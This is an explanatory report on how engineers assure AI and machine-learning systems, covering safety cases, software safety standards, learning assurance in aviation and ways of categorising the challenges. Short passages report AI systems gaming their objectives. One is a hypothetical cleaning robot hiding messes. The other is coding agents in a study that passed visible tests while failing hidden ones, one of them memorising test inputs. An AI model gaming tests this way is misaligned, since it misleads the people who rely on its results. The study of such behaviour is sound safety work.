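# The Challenges of Assuring AI Systems and How They Have Been Categorised

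## What does it mean to assure an AI system?

Assuring an AI system means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. "Assurance" means both this confidence and the work of producing it. Engineers have assured aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields. AI systems are harder to assure because much of their behaviour comes from training on data, whereas the established methods start from behaviour that people have specified in writing.

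Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from a British defence laboratory, describes assurance as a compelling case that a system deserves trust, but not a guarantee of complete safety. How strong the case has to be depends on risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with the severity of its consequences. It also depends on exposure, so a type of airliner that flies in large numbers for years needs far more evidence than a few machines that run for a week.

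A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an exposed blade or a car that brakes for no reason. Engineers remove the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the others. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and someone has to accept it. That acceptance holds only under stated conditions. For an automated vehicle, these conditions are called the operational design domain, and might be dry motorways in daylight. If it starts to snow, the acceptance no longer applies, even if every part of the vehicle still works.

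Assuring an AI system involves both verification and validation. Verification checks the system against its specification, the explicit statement of what it must and must not do. Validation checks both the system and the specification against what people need. Dstl phrases verification as the question "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?" A system can fully meet its specification and still not meet people's needs.

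Fang and Johnson (2019), in *Three Reasons Why*, add that standards treat assurance in up to three ways: as the reasoning for why a system is safe, the process of developing and recording that reasoning, and a relationship between the person making the argument and the person they must persuade. The relationship is easy to overlook because people who share a standard rarely need to state who is persuading whom.

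Developers usually record the reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases developed in industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that they now feature in the safety policies of leading developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available.

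### A safety case for a machine with a blade

The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, explains IEC 61508, its general standard for safety-related electronics, with the example of a simple machine (IEC, 2004). A hinged cover guards a rotating blade, and an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade. A switch on the cover must cut power to the motor and apply a brake before the blade can injure anyone.

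Engineers need a hazard analysis to work out what the protection has to do. They might find that the brake must act by the time the cover has risen 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. They also need a risk assessment to work out how dependable the protection has to be, based on how bad an injury could be (a bruise, or the loss of a hand) and how often people lift the cover (many times a day, or less than once a month). IEC 61508 has four grades of dependability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. The protection in the example needs SIL 2.

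A safety case for cleaning the machine could then run like this:

- Claim: trained staff can clean the machine with acceptable risk.
- Argument: the moving blade is the hazard, so the claim holds if the protection stops the blade in time, and does so dependably. Three smaller claims have to be true.
  - The requirement is right. Evidence: the hazard analysis, with measurements of the gap under the cover and of how quickly a hand can reach the blade.
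  - The machine meets the requirement. Evidence: timed stops on the finished machine.
  - The protection is dependable enough for SIL 2. Evidence: failure records for the switch, the circuit and the brake.

The claims are the statements to be shown, the evidence is the facts the case rests on, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. Much of the layout's value is that it makes the case easier to challenge. For example, timed stops with a new brake only support a claim about new brakes, so a reviewer will ask about worn ones. The reviewer may also ask what happens if an impatient operator tapes down the switch.

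Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents such a case as a diagram. A claim becomes a "goal", the step that divides a goal into smaller ones becomes a "strategy", and an item of evidence becomes a "solution". Other symbols show context, assumptions and justifications. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference text for the notation, also provides for arguments against a claim. Dstl expects developers to look for such counter-evidence and considers that those who have found none have probably not looked hard enough.

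### How engineers assure conventional software

Suppose a small program sits between the switch and the brake, and the brake takes 0.8 seconds to stop the blade. That leaves 0.2 seconds for everything else, and the designers might allot half of it to the program. The software requirement is then to cut the power within 0.1 seconds of the switch opening. A programmer turns this requirement into a design, such as reading the switch every 0.02 seconds, and then into a few lines of code. Each level exists to satisfy the one above, and a reviewer can check that it does.

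Engineers call these links traceability. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) defines verification in terms of them, requiring each level of specification, and the code itself, to "fully and exclusively" implement the requirements of the level above. "Exclusively" matters as much as "fully" because code that implements no requirement may do things nobody has analysed.

Goodloe defines functional correctness mathematically in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper. A system S is functionally correct if, whenever the starting conditions ψ are true and S runs, S finishes in a state where the requirement φ is true. Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" when engineers can refine it to this degree of precision. An actionable specification also defines wrong behaviour, so a tester can write down the right answer before running the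 test.

Testers of conventional software also measure how much of the program their tests exercise. For the most critical aircraft software, the DO-178C guidelines call for tests that invoke every entry and exit point, produce every outcome of every decision, and give every condition inside a decision each of its possible values. Programmers keep the software simple, typically by avoiding recursion and not allocating memory while the program runs, which makes its behaviour easier to predict.

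Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. A practical reason, according to IEC, is that complex electronic systems have too many possible behaviours to test them all. Assurance therefore depends heavily on the chain from requirement to code, which gives engineers grounds for expecting the system to behave in untested cases as it did in tested ones.

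### The 4+1 principles

Software safety standards differ between industries in their terms and detail. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, a 2013 paper from the University of York, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identified four principles that the standards have in common and a fifth that applies across the other four. They called the set "4+1".

| Principle | A typical measure |
|---|---|
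| 1. Software safety requirements address the software's contribution to system hazards. | Fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a hazard to the failures that could cause it |
| 2. The intent of those requirements stays intact as engineers break them down. | Tracing each lower-level requirement to the one above and reviewing whether it still serves the purpose |
| 3. The software satisfies the requirements. | Testing with measured coverage, and formal proof for critical parts |
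| 4. Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software. | Analysis of the ways the software could fail and of the effects |
| 4+1. Confidence in all of this matches the software's contribution to risk. | Integrity levels such as SIL, with more rigorous evidence at higher levels |

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the first four principles with real failures. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's bloodstream, registered one key press as several, so a nurse trying to enter 10 mL an hour could set the pump to 100. The first principle calls for requirements that name the specific failure, since a requirement for "correct" software would not have singled out this danger.

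The case behind the second principle is the most instructive for AI. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Deploying the spoilers or thrust reversers in the air could be catastrophic, so the designers were right to require that both stay off until the aircraft was on the ground. The software needed a test for "on the ground". In simplified form, it released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it released the reversers only on the weight condition. The pilots had banked the aircraft to the right against an expected crosswind but met a tailwind instead. It touched down on one side, and its wheel slid over the water without reaching 72 knots. Neither condition held, so the software kept the spoilers and reversers off, exactly as its specification required, and the aircraft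 ran off the runway into an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died.

The example for the third principle is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably because a software error shut down the descent engines too early. The tests had not put enough stress on the software's handling of brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. The example for the fourth is an incident aboard a Boeing 777 in 2005. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a back-up. But a restart erased the record of the fault, and when the back-up also failed, the software went back to using the broken accelerometer. The crew had to disengage the autopilot and fly the aircraft back to Perth. No requirement had called for this software behaviour, which was a side effect of a design decision.

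The last principle is that the evidence required for a system should be proportionate to how much safety depends on it. The primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 has no further safeguard behind it, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a separate hard-wired system can protect the reactor if the computerised one fails. Because the two systems are sufficiently independent, the engineers could accept less evidence for the software than if it were the only protection.

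### How a learned component comes about

Suppose the manufacturer of the blade machine replaces the cover with a camera and a program that must stop the blade whenever a hand comes near. Nobody knows how to write rules that identify a hand from the brightness values in an image, so the engineers use machine learning.

Engineers begin by collecting images and labelling each one "hand" or "no hand". They then set up a model, nowadays usually a neural network, which has many layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted combination of its inputs, and the weights are the model's parameters. The weights start at some base value, and the output is useless at first. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly compares the output with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The engineers control this process through settings such as the size of each adjustment. They hope the finished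 model will generalise, giving correct answers for images that were not in the training data.

This is supervised learning. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, distinguishes it from unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, and from reinforcement learning, where engineers express the model's goal as a numerical reward. Some systems keep learning in operation. Adelard considers these infeasible to assure in most cases, since a developer would have to show that every possible change of behaviour is safe, and its analysis mostly assumes that training ends before deployment.

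Engineers keep some data out of training. They use "validation data" to follow progress during training, and independent test data to judge the result. The term "validation data" causes confusion because safety engineers use "validation" to mean checking whether a system serves the real need, which is much broader than checking a model against a held-back portion of its own dataset.

The chain of requirements for the camera stops almost at once. The top requirement is clear: stop the blade within a second if a hand comes within, say, 20 cm. The next would have to define a hand in terms of image values, including hands in wet gloves and hands half hidden by a cleaning cloth. Goodloe raises the same problem for a program that classifies pictures of birds, asking what the specification of a hummingbird would be, even though an engineer may have many gigabytes of examples.

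Engineers can still inspect the code, but it is general-purpose arithmetic that would work equally well for detecting birds. The weights make it a hand detector, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In place of the missing levels, the engineers have the training data, which, according to Dstl, partly expresses the requirements by giving examples of what counts as a hand. Adelard finds that the lack of a specification and the opacity of the finished model together make hazard analysis very difficult.

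The problem affects some learned components more than others. Goodloe points to ACAS Xu, a system that warns of aircraft collisions and advises pilots on manoeuvres. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write an actionable specification for a learned version and test against it. The problem is hardest for perception, which is also where machine learning has the most to offer.

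### Harm without a fault

The car industry met this problem early and wrote a separate standard for it. The older of its two main safety standards, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions include short circuits and programming errors. The standard assumes that the intended function is safe, so danger comes only from departures from it.

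That premise is doubtful for a car that has to perceive its surroundings. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers harm from a function that works as built but is insufficient. The insufficiency can lie in the specification, as it did at Warsaw, or in performance, as when a camera system with no defect fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It leads to harm when a particular circumstance, called a "triggering condition", exposes it. ISO considers these factors especially relevant to functions that use machine learning, and the standard explicitly covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

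One of the standard's examples is a motorway assistant that steers while the driver keeps watch and a second camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the assistant steers wrongly under one triggering condition while the driver is not looking, and the second camera fails to detect the driver's inattention under another triggering condition. This could happen without any part of the car needing repair.

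Manufacturers who follow ISO 21448 therefore have to evaluate known dangerous scenarios, estimate the residual risk from unknown ones, and watch for incidents after release. They also need a criterion for acceptable risk, which ISO suggests could be based on traffic statistics and set as a maximum of one accident per given number of kilometres. This differs considerably from showing that a program matches its specification. ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 and deliberate attacks, so a manufacturer needs both standards, and others for security.

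### Rushby's report of 1988

The difficulty is much older than today's neural networks. Rushby wrote the 1988 report for NASA, which was considering "intelligent cockpit aids" to help pilots diagnose faults and plan flights. The AI of the time consisted mainly of expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from human specialists. Rushby found that established methods of testing and measuring reliability all assume there is a way to tell whether a program has failed. AI software lacked one because, when it came to requirements and specifications, "generally there aren't any". A wrong diagnosis could look reasonable until someone took the engine apart. Very similar inputs could also produce very different outputs, so it was risky to predict from test cases how the program would behave on other inputs.

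Rushby proposed splitting the requirements into two kinds. Requirements such as input formats and speed could be specified as strictly as for any other program. The part that called for expertise needed two standards, a desired level of competence and a minimum one. The desired level could stay vague, but the minimum had to be precise, because Rushby expected that the use of AI in serious applications might depend less on how well a system performs than on formal guarantees of "how badly it can perform". For example, a program that loads cargo planes may pack them about as well as an experienced quartermaster, but it must never put the centre of gravity outside the permitted range, a limit engineers can verify without a theory of good packing.

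In 1988, Rushby thought that many developers of expert systems could have written requirements but had not done so. The rules in those systems could also be read. Developers of a learned hand detector can neither write such requirements nor read rules in it, so better discipline would not solve the problem. The idea of a guaranteed minimum still applies to some learned systems. Goodloe observes that a program can check during flight whether a learned autopilot has stayed inside a permitted area, although no such check exists for whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat.

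### Why researchers sort the difficulty into categories

In 2019, Fang and Johnson revisited Rushby's report and judged many of the issues it raised largely unresolved. They found broad agreement on the individual problems of assuring machine learning but no shared understanding of how they fit together, which hindered communication among safety engineers, machine-learning developers and regulators.

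Suppose a developer reports that the hand detector is right 99.9% of the time on a set of test images, and considers this a good result. The safety engineer works out that, if hands approach the blade 200 times a day and the same rate holds for each approach, the machine will miss a hand about once every five days. The regulator wants to know who chose the images and what reason there is to think they resemble this factory. All three are discussing assurance, but an improvement that satisfies the developer may do nothing to address the concerns of the safety engineer or the regulator.

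Categorising the challenges is meant to give such people a shared way to see what a given method solves and what it leaves open. Fang and Johnson grouped the challenges by the three places where they saw the safety argument break down. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) instead starts from the causes of uncertainty in the argument and uses them to find the gaps between AI-based and conventional systems.

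## Where does the safety argument break when a system learns from data?

Fang and Johnson examined the structure of the safety argument. In a short paper for a workshop at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, they compared a conventional machine with one that learns and identified three places where the argument fails for the learning machine.

### Three views of assurance

They begin with the three views of assurance in safety standards, which they call outcome, process and relationship.

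The reasoning that assurance produces often starts as the developers' mental model, which they usually have to record in test reports, risk models and safety cases so that auditors and regulators can examine it.

The process has two parts. Developers reduce risk through good engineering, which some people call "ensurance", and they document what they did and why it is enough. A company can do one well and the other badly. For example, it might fit an excellent brake to the blade machine but keep no record of the timed stops.

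The relationship is the one in the everyday phrase "I assure you that...", which needs a speaker and a listener.

### Two warehouse vehicles

Factories and warehouses have used automated guided vehicles for more than thirty years, mainly for simple, repetitive jobs such as moving stock. Fang and Johnson compare them with newer self-guided vehicles, which find their own way.

| | Automated guided vehicle | Self-guided vehicle |
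|---|---|---|
| Path | Planned in advance | Unplanned |
| Map of surroundings | Static | Updated as things change |
| People | Kept apart from the vehicle | Work alongside it |
| Sensing | Simple, such as detecting a magnetic strip | Complex, such as detecting "a person" |
| Decisions | Programmed | Autonomous |

Both vehicles may be required to avoid collisions. The self-guided vehicle also has to recognise people, which changes what engineers can show about its sensing.

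For the older vehicle, let S be the true state of the world, such as the distance to the nearest object, and let D be the sensed data. Then:

S = D + ε

where ε is the sensor's error. Engineers can study the causes of this error, reduce it and put a limit on it. If the vehicle must stay 30 cm away from any object and needs 50 cm to stop, it has to start braking at a true distance of at least 80 cm. With a proximity sensor that is never wrong by more than 2 cm, the designers can make the brake act at a reading of 82 cm. The requirement on the vehicle has become a requirement on the sensor, and a technician can check the sensor on a bench.

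No sensor directly measures "person". A camera delivers red, green and blue values, and a further step, F, has to turn them into a verdict:

S = F(D) + δ

Here S is whether a person is present, D still contains the camera's error ε, and δ is the error that remains after F has processed the image. Since "person" is a category and not a quantity, the plus sign isn't literal addition, and it is easier to think of δ as how often the verdict is wrong.

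F is difficult to write by hand, so developers train a model to approximate it. Fang and Johnson note that the result is sensitive to many things, including the distribution of the data, the accuracy of the sensor and the model's parameters, and that this prevents engineers from translating safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for its sensors. Suppose the vehicle may miss no more than one person in 100,000 encounters. To work out how noisy the camera may be, engineers would need to know how δ changes as the image gets worse. They could calculate this for a simple formula, but for a trained network they usually have to measure it, and the measurement describes only the images they used. Even with a perfect camera, the network can misread an image, and its error rate may be quite different in a bright aisle and in a cold store where everyone wears a hood.

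In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, which Fang and Johnson draw on, Banks and Ashmore (2019) assess machine learning against the 4+1 principles. They judge that, under the practices of the time, developers using machine learning could adequately satisfy only two of the five: setting safety requirements at system level and matching confidence to risk. Developers could not adequately satisfy the other three because nobody can write down the system's exact behaviour in detailed requirements, verify it, or predict it well enough to identify the hazards.

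### Tests without a context

Safety standards require developers to run certain tests, such as timing analysis, which checks whether a program responds quickly enough. In conventional software, passing these tests supports the claim that the whole system is safe, because each tested requirement is derived from a requirement on the whole system. A learned component can pass the same tests and still behave dangerously, because the tests examine its code and its behaviour comes mostly from training. Fang and Johnson call this challenge "specifying tests without considering contexts".

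Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no messes. The robot might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something opaque. This could happen even if its code had no bugs, because of the semantic gap between what the designers intended, a clean office, and what they specified, no visible mess.

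Fang and Johnson concede in a footnote that traditional systems can also pass their tests and be unsafe, as the A320 at Warsaw was. They add that there is "exponentially more uncertainty" with machine learning, but offer no measurement. A more useful difference is that a trained network has no written thresholds for a reviewer to question. Anyone who read the A320's specification could find the figures of 12 tons and 72 knots and ask what would happen on a wet runway.

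Experiments on AI agents that write software provide evidence of how misleading a passed test can be. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads a data format to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which checked features one at a time. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

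The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden ones varied widely. When a task's reference solution was under 10,000 lines, the gap between the two pass rates was at most 21 percentage points. When it was over 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

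Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. Weaker models had larger gaps, and some of them may have been unable to make the features work together. The result is the same for someone relying on the visible tests. The researchers could at least expose the problem by deriving better tests from their specification, but the developers of a person detector have no such specification.

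### A context without tests

The opposite problem arises when a goal is sensible but nobody knows how to demonstrate that it has been met. Fang and Johnson say several earlier papers clearly describe the conditions under which a learned component's behaviour would stay within bounds, but object that these descriptions came with no tests. One goal, from an outline safety case for object detection in automated cars, reads: "The function is robust against distributional shift in the environment".

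Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. In the warehouse, it could come from winter coats or a new design of trolley. Engineers can test the detector against any change they think of, but the goal also covers changes nobody has thought of.

The criticism is a little harsh, because the outline does suggest sources of evidence, such as checks that the training data cover known critical situations and monitors that compare what the car meets on the road with what its designers assumed. But the outline gives no way to decide how much of this evidence would be enough.

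Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, worked on that question for the same year's SAFECOMP workshops. They treat the component as having a contract: if certain assumptions A hold, it must deliver certain guarantees G. The claim to be shown is then

P(G | A) > p

where p is the required probability. A good test score supports this claim only under further conditions. The test images must be capable of exposing the relevant faults and must represent the conditions of use. The score must also correlate with performance in the field, and there must be grounds for extending it to inputs that nobody tested.

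In one experiment, researchers tested a detector that has to find partly hidden pedestrians, such as those behind a baby stroller. They masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 street images from Munich and observed parts of the network that respond to the lower body. One of these parts had an activation rate of about 81% on the original images and 25% on the masked ones. An overall test score would not have revealed this dependence on visible legs. The experiment does not show how many half-hidden pedestrians the detector would miss, but it gives a reviewer a specific reason to ask whether the test set contains enough of them.

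### No link to the overall safety argument

Even with clear goals and good tests, an argument about a learned component may give little evidence about whether anyone will get hurt. The main claim in the outline for automated cars is that the residual risk from the object detector's insufficiencies is acceptable. Fang and Johnson liken this to using reliability as a measure of safety, but a component can violate its requirements without causing unsafe behaviour and can meet them without ensuring safety.

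In the warehouse, a detector might miss a person behind a fence 40 metres away, an error that endangers nobody. Another detector might find 99.99% of people but miss those kneeling beside a pallet in the vehicle's path, who would be among the least able to jump clear.

Even if "risk" in the outline already refers to harm, the claim is only meaningful once someone has worked out how detection errors lead to injuries. The outline leaves that work to a separate argument about the whole car.

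The same step was still missing from some work two years later. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) criticises a safety-case template that has two sample claims at different levels. One is that an automated vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The other is that its object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no argument for how the second figure affects the first.

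Fang and Johnson propose breaking requirements down by the safety properties of the domain, rather than by hardware and software functions as in current practice. This requires a detailed understanding of how people and machines already avoid accidents, which accident records do not provide. For example, advocates of automated vehicles often cite a statistic that humans cause 94% of road accidents. The figure does not count the accidents that human drivers prevent, so it cannot show how many accidents would happen if software drove instead.

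People in a warehouse habitually stay off the designated path of a guided vehicle, so part of the vehicle's safety comes from their behaviour. A self-guided vehicle has no designated path to avoid. Fang and Johnson argue that its design should incorporate the intent behind those habits. Engineers who studied only the person detector would probably miss this requirement.

### Methods that address the three challenges

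Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) developed AMLAS, the most comprehensive later method, at the University of York and describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its users derive the requirements for a learned component from those for the whole system, which gives the tests a context and connects them to hazards. They must also carry out at least one verification activity for each requirement.

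Other methods address one part of the problem. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) deals with goals that lack evidence, using an argument structure built around a numerical safety target for the component. Others deal with the link between the component and the whole system. Salay and colleagues relate the probability of a crash to particular patterns of misperception, while *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses fault trees to divide a system's safety target among its components. SACE, an eight-stage method summarised in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), produces a safety case for a whole autonomous system in its environment.

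Requiring a test for every goal does not guarantee that a good test exists. AMLAS acknowledges this for mathematical proof. Proving that a network gives the same answer for one image when its pixel values change by less than 0.06 reveals little about how it will perform in rain. The component's safety case also explicitly assumes that engineers have correctly defined the requirements they allocated to it, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) cautions that traditional approaches to specifying requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

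### What the three-part model leaves out

Amodei and colleagues sort technical problems by what went wrong in development. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective, found it impractical to check frequently against the right one, or had the right objective but inadequate training data or an inadequate model. Fang and Johnson sort gaps in an argument, so a single technical problem can fall into any of their categories. For distribution shift, for example, a safety case might rely only on tests of the code and leave the problem out. It might include robustness to distribution shift as a goal but have no evidence for it, or have convincing evidence of stable accuracy but no explanation of how accuracy affects injuries. A reviewer can use Fang and Johnson's model to find which step is missing from a draft. It is less useful to an engineer trying to make a detector recognise people in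 winter coats.

An argument can also include every step and still be wrong because of the data. Suppose none of the warehouse images shows anyone kneeling. The engineers derive a requirement to detect people in the vehicle's path from a proper hazard analysis, and the detector passes its test because the test images come from the same collection. None of the three challenges describes this fault well. Fang and Johnson mention data mainly as one of the influences on F, although Banks and Ashmore had already argued that training data replace a learned system's detailed requirements. Banks and Ashmore had also listed nine areas in which developers need confidence in the data. AMLAS has a separate stage for data.

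The three challenges also leave out the relationship view of assurance. Fang and Johnson expect AI to require a new way of thinking about trust, but place the subject outside the scope of their paper. The omission is significant because developers and regulators had lost much of their shared basis for judging a safety argument. Burton and colleagues noted in 2019 that existing safety standards did not define accepted methods for evaluating machine learning in safety-critical uses, so assessors would inevitably question the strength of any safety case. A developer and a regulator could agree on the structure of an argument and still disagree about whether 383 test images were enough.

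The two equations apply to perception, where there is a true state to compare with the output. The self-guided vehicle also has to choose its route, and no true state determines whether it should pass a worker on the left or wait. The right choice depends on what happens next, including how the worker reacts. Reward hacking can arise in systems that choose actions, so the three challenges apply more widely than the equations. However, the paper does not explain how requirements would break down for a learned planner.

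Finally, Fang and Johnson do not work through a safety case. They give no hazard analysis, safety target or test results for the self-guided vehicle, so it is hard to judge whether the categories would cover every fault in a real argument, or whether two reviewers would classify the same fault in the same way. For instance, an accuracy test with no stated connection to injuries could count as either a test without a context or a missing link to the overall safety argument.

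## Should the problem be divided by development stage, by property or by source of uncertainty?

Suppose again that none of the warehouse images shows a worker kneeling. An engineer will ask at what stage someone should have noticed, a regulator will ask which property the detector lacks, and the person writing the safety case will ask what similar gaps remain. These questions correspond to three ways researchers have divided the assurance problem, by stage of development, by property and by source of uncertainty. The divisions overlap and work better together, because a safety case needs tasks that produce evidence, claims for the evidence to support, and a way to look for what is missing.

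### Four stages of development

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys the methods for producing evidence that a learned component is safe enough for its intended use. It divides the lifecycle into four stages and names the properties that the output of each stage should have.

| Stage | What developers do | What the product should be |
|---|---|---|
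| Data management | Collect, label, extend and analyse the data | Relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| Model learning | Choose a type of model, train it and tune the training settings | Performant, robust, reusable and interpretable |
| Model verification | Turn requirements into tests and mathematical properties, then check the model against them | Comprehensive, contextually relevant and comprehensible |
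| Model deployment | Build the model into the system, monitor it and update it | Fit for purpose, tolerated and adaptable |

A robust model performs well on inputs unlike those in its training data, such as images of a flooded road or from a failing sensor. Reusability is on the list because training a complex model can take weeks, so developers often start from an existing one. For example, a network trained to recognise faces may already respond to features that show an operator is tired. But any fault in the old model can carry over to the new one.

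The aims for verification apply to the evidence rather than the model. Results are contextually relevant if they relate to conditions the system will operate in. For a car, showing that the system tolerates different weather is more relevant than showing that it tolerates a change in image contrast. Results are comprehensible if the people who use them, including regulators, can see what was guaranteed and under which assumptions.

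"Tolerated" is an unusual aim because it places a demand on the rest of the system. Ashmore and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a learned model to be as reliable as a conventional component, so the system has to detect a wrong output and replace it. The replacement could be a fixed safe value, the last good output, or the output of a conventional program. In the warehouse, a simple laser scanner could stop the vehicle whenever anything came within a metre, whatever the person detector reported. A ten-metre limit would also protect people, but the vehicle would hardly ever move, so the hard part is to design a monitor that protects people and still leaves the model enough freedom to be useful.

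The stages form a loop. If a model performs poorly during training, the team writes a report on its deficits and returns to data management to collect or create more data. A model that does well enough goes on to verification, where the team tests it on a separate data set. If its error is too high, or if it violates a property that the team has tried to prove, the team goes back to data management or model learning, depending on what the results show about the cause. Data that the system gathers after deployment can start another round.

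Ashmore and colleagues give an example of how test failures can guide data collection. Researchers can produce many images that a car detector gets wrong and tabulate the features of each, such as the car's model, the surroundings and the brightness. The table might show that the detector misses white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads, so the data team would know exactly what to collect. Ashmore and colleagues found no comparable method for using a failed test to decide how to change the model or training settings, so returning to the model learning stage involves a good deal of trial and error.

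Repeating the loop also weakens the evidence. If engineers keep retraining until the model passes the same set of verification images, the images have in effect shaped its development, and passing is weaker evidence than it would have been on the first attempt. The safety case therefore needs to record how many attempts preceded the pass and whether the final test used fresh data.

The loop does not help with the kneeling workers. The training and verification images came from the same collection, so the detector passes verification and nothing is sent back to an earlier stage. The four-stage framing does locate the fault in the completeness of the data. But Ashmore and colleagues list measuring completeness across the conditions of use as one of the survey's 35 open challenges.

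For someone writing a safety case, the stages provide a list of tasks, the evidence each task should produce, and a way to assign each failure to a stage. But a developer could work through all 14 aims and still have no argument connecting them to an acceptable risk of injury. The survey covers how a model is deployed within a system but explicitly excludes the assurance of the whole system. Most of the aims also have no threshold for deciding whether they have been met. For instance, engineers can measure how much of a network their tests exercise, but Ashmore and colleagues found no evidence of how much assurance a given level of coverage provides, so nobody could say how much was enough.

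### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators also organise the work by stage, because they already certify conventional software largely by checking how developers produced it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version for machine learning "learning assurance". Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well enough on new inputs.

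Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. EASA draws a W. The first half leads to a trained and verified model, and the second half covers putting this model onto its final hardware and verifying it again. The second check is necessary because different hardware may represent numbers differently, which can change the model's accuracy.

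The MLEAP research consortium assessed methods for showing that data are representative, that a model generalises, and that both the model and its learning algorithm are robust. It tried out methods on complex aviation examples and proposed a development pipeline that implements the W. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 notice about the final report, links the findings to the agency's rulemaking on AI. EASA has also consulted on a third issue of its AI Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and facts. In September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for particular aviation domains, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

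The aviation industry is writing a standard to go with these rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that develop aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019, and its main document is ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to set out good practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

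SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains why the committee thought existing standards were insufficient. Those standards rely on designs that people can understand and trace back to functional requirements, and people cannot do this with a learned model.

The committee separates the learned part of a system from the rest. This part, called a "machine learning constituent", consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. In a camera system that detects runways, it might be a neural network and the code that resizes each image before the network receives it. The new standard applies to the constituent, and the established standards still apply to everything else, so manufacturers can keep most of their existing process.

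The first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, and it leaves out human factors and information security. Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level, from E up to A, according to how severe the effects of a failure would be. The August 2025 draft stops at level C, so manufacturers could not use it for the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

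Publication of ED-324 has slipped several times. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited outside reviewers to comment on the draft that same month. In late 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gave a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish companion reports on reinforcement learning and on worked examples by the end of June 2027.

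A finished standard would give safety-case authors an agreement about which activities and records a regulator can expect, which the academic survey could not. This would restore some of the common ground that developers and assessors lost when machine learning arrived, but it would still leave much of the safety argument to others. In the 2025 presentation, the committee equated safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. That is sound only if someone has derived the thresholds from possible harm. The committee leaves that task to the hazard assessment of the aircraft and its systems, which the older standards govern.

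### Seven properties

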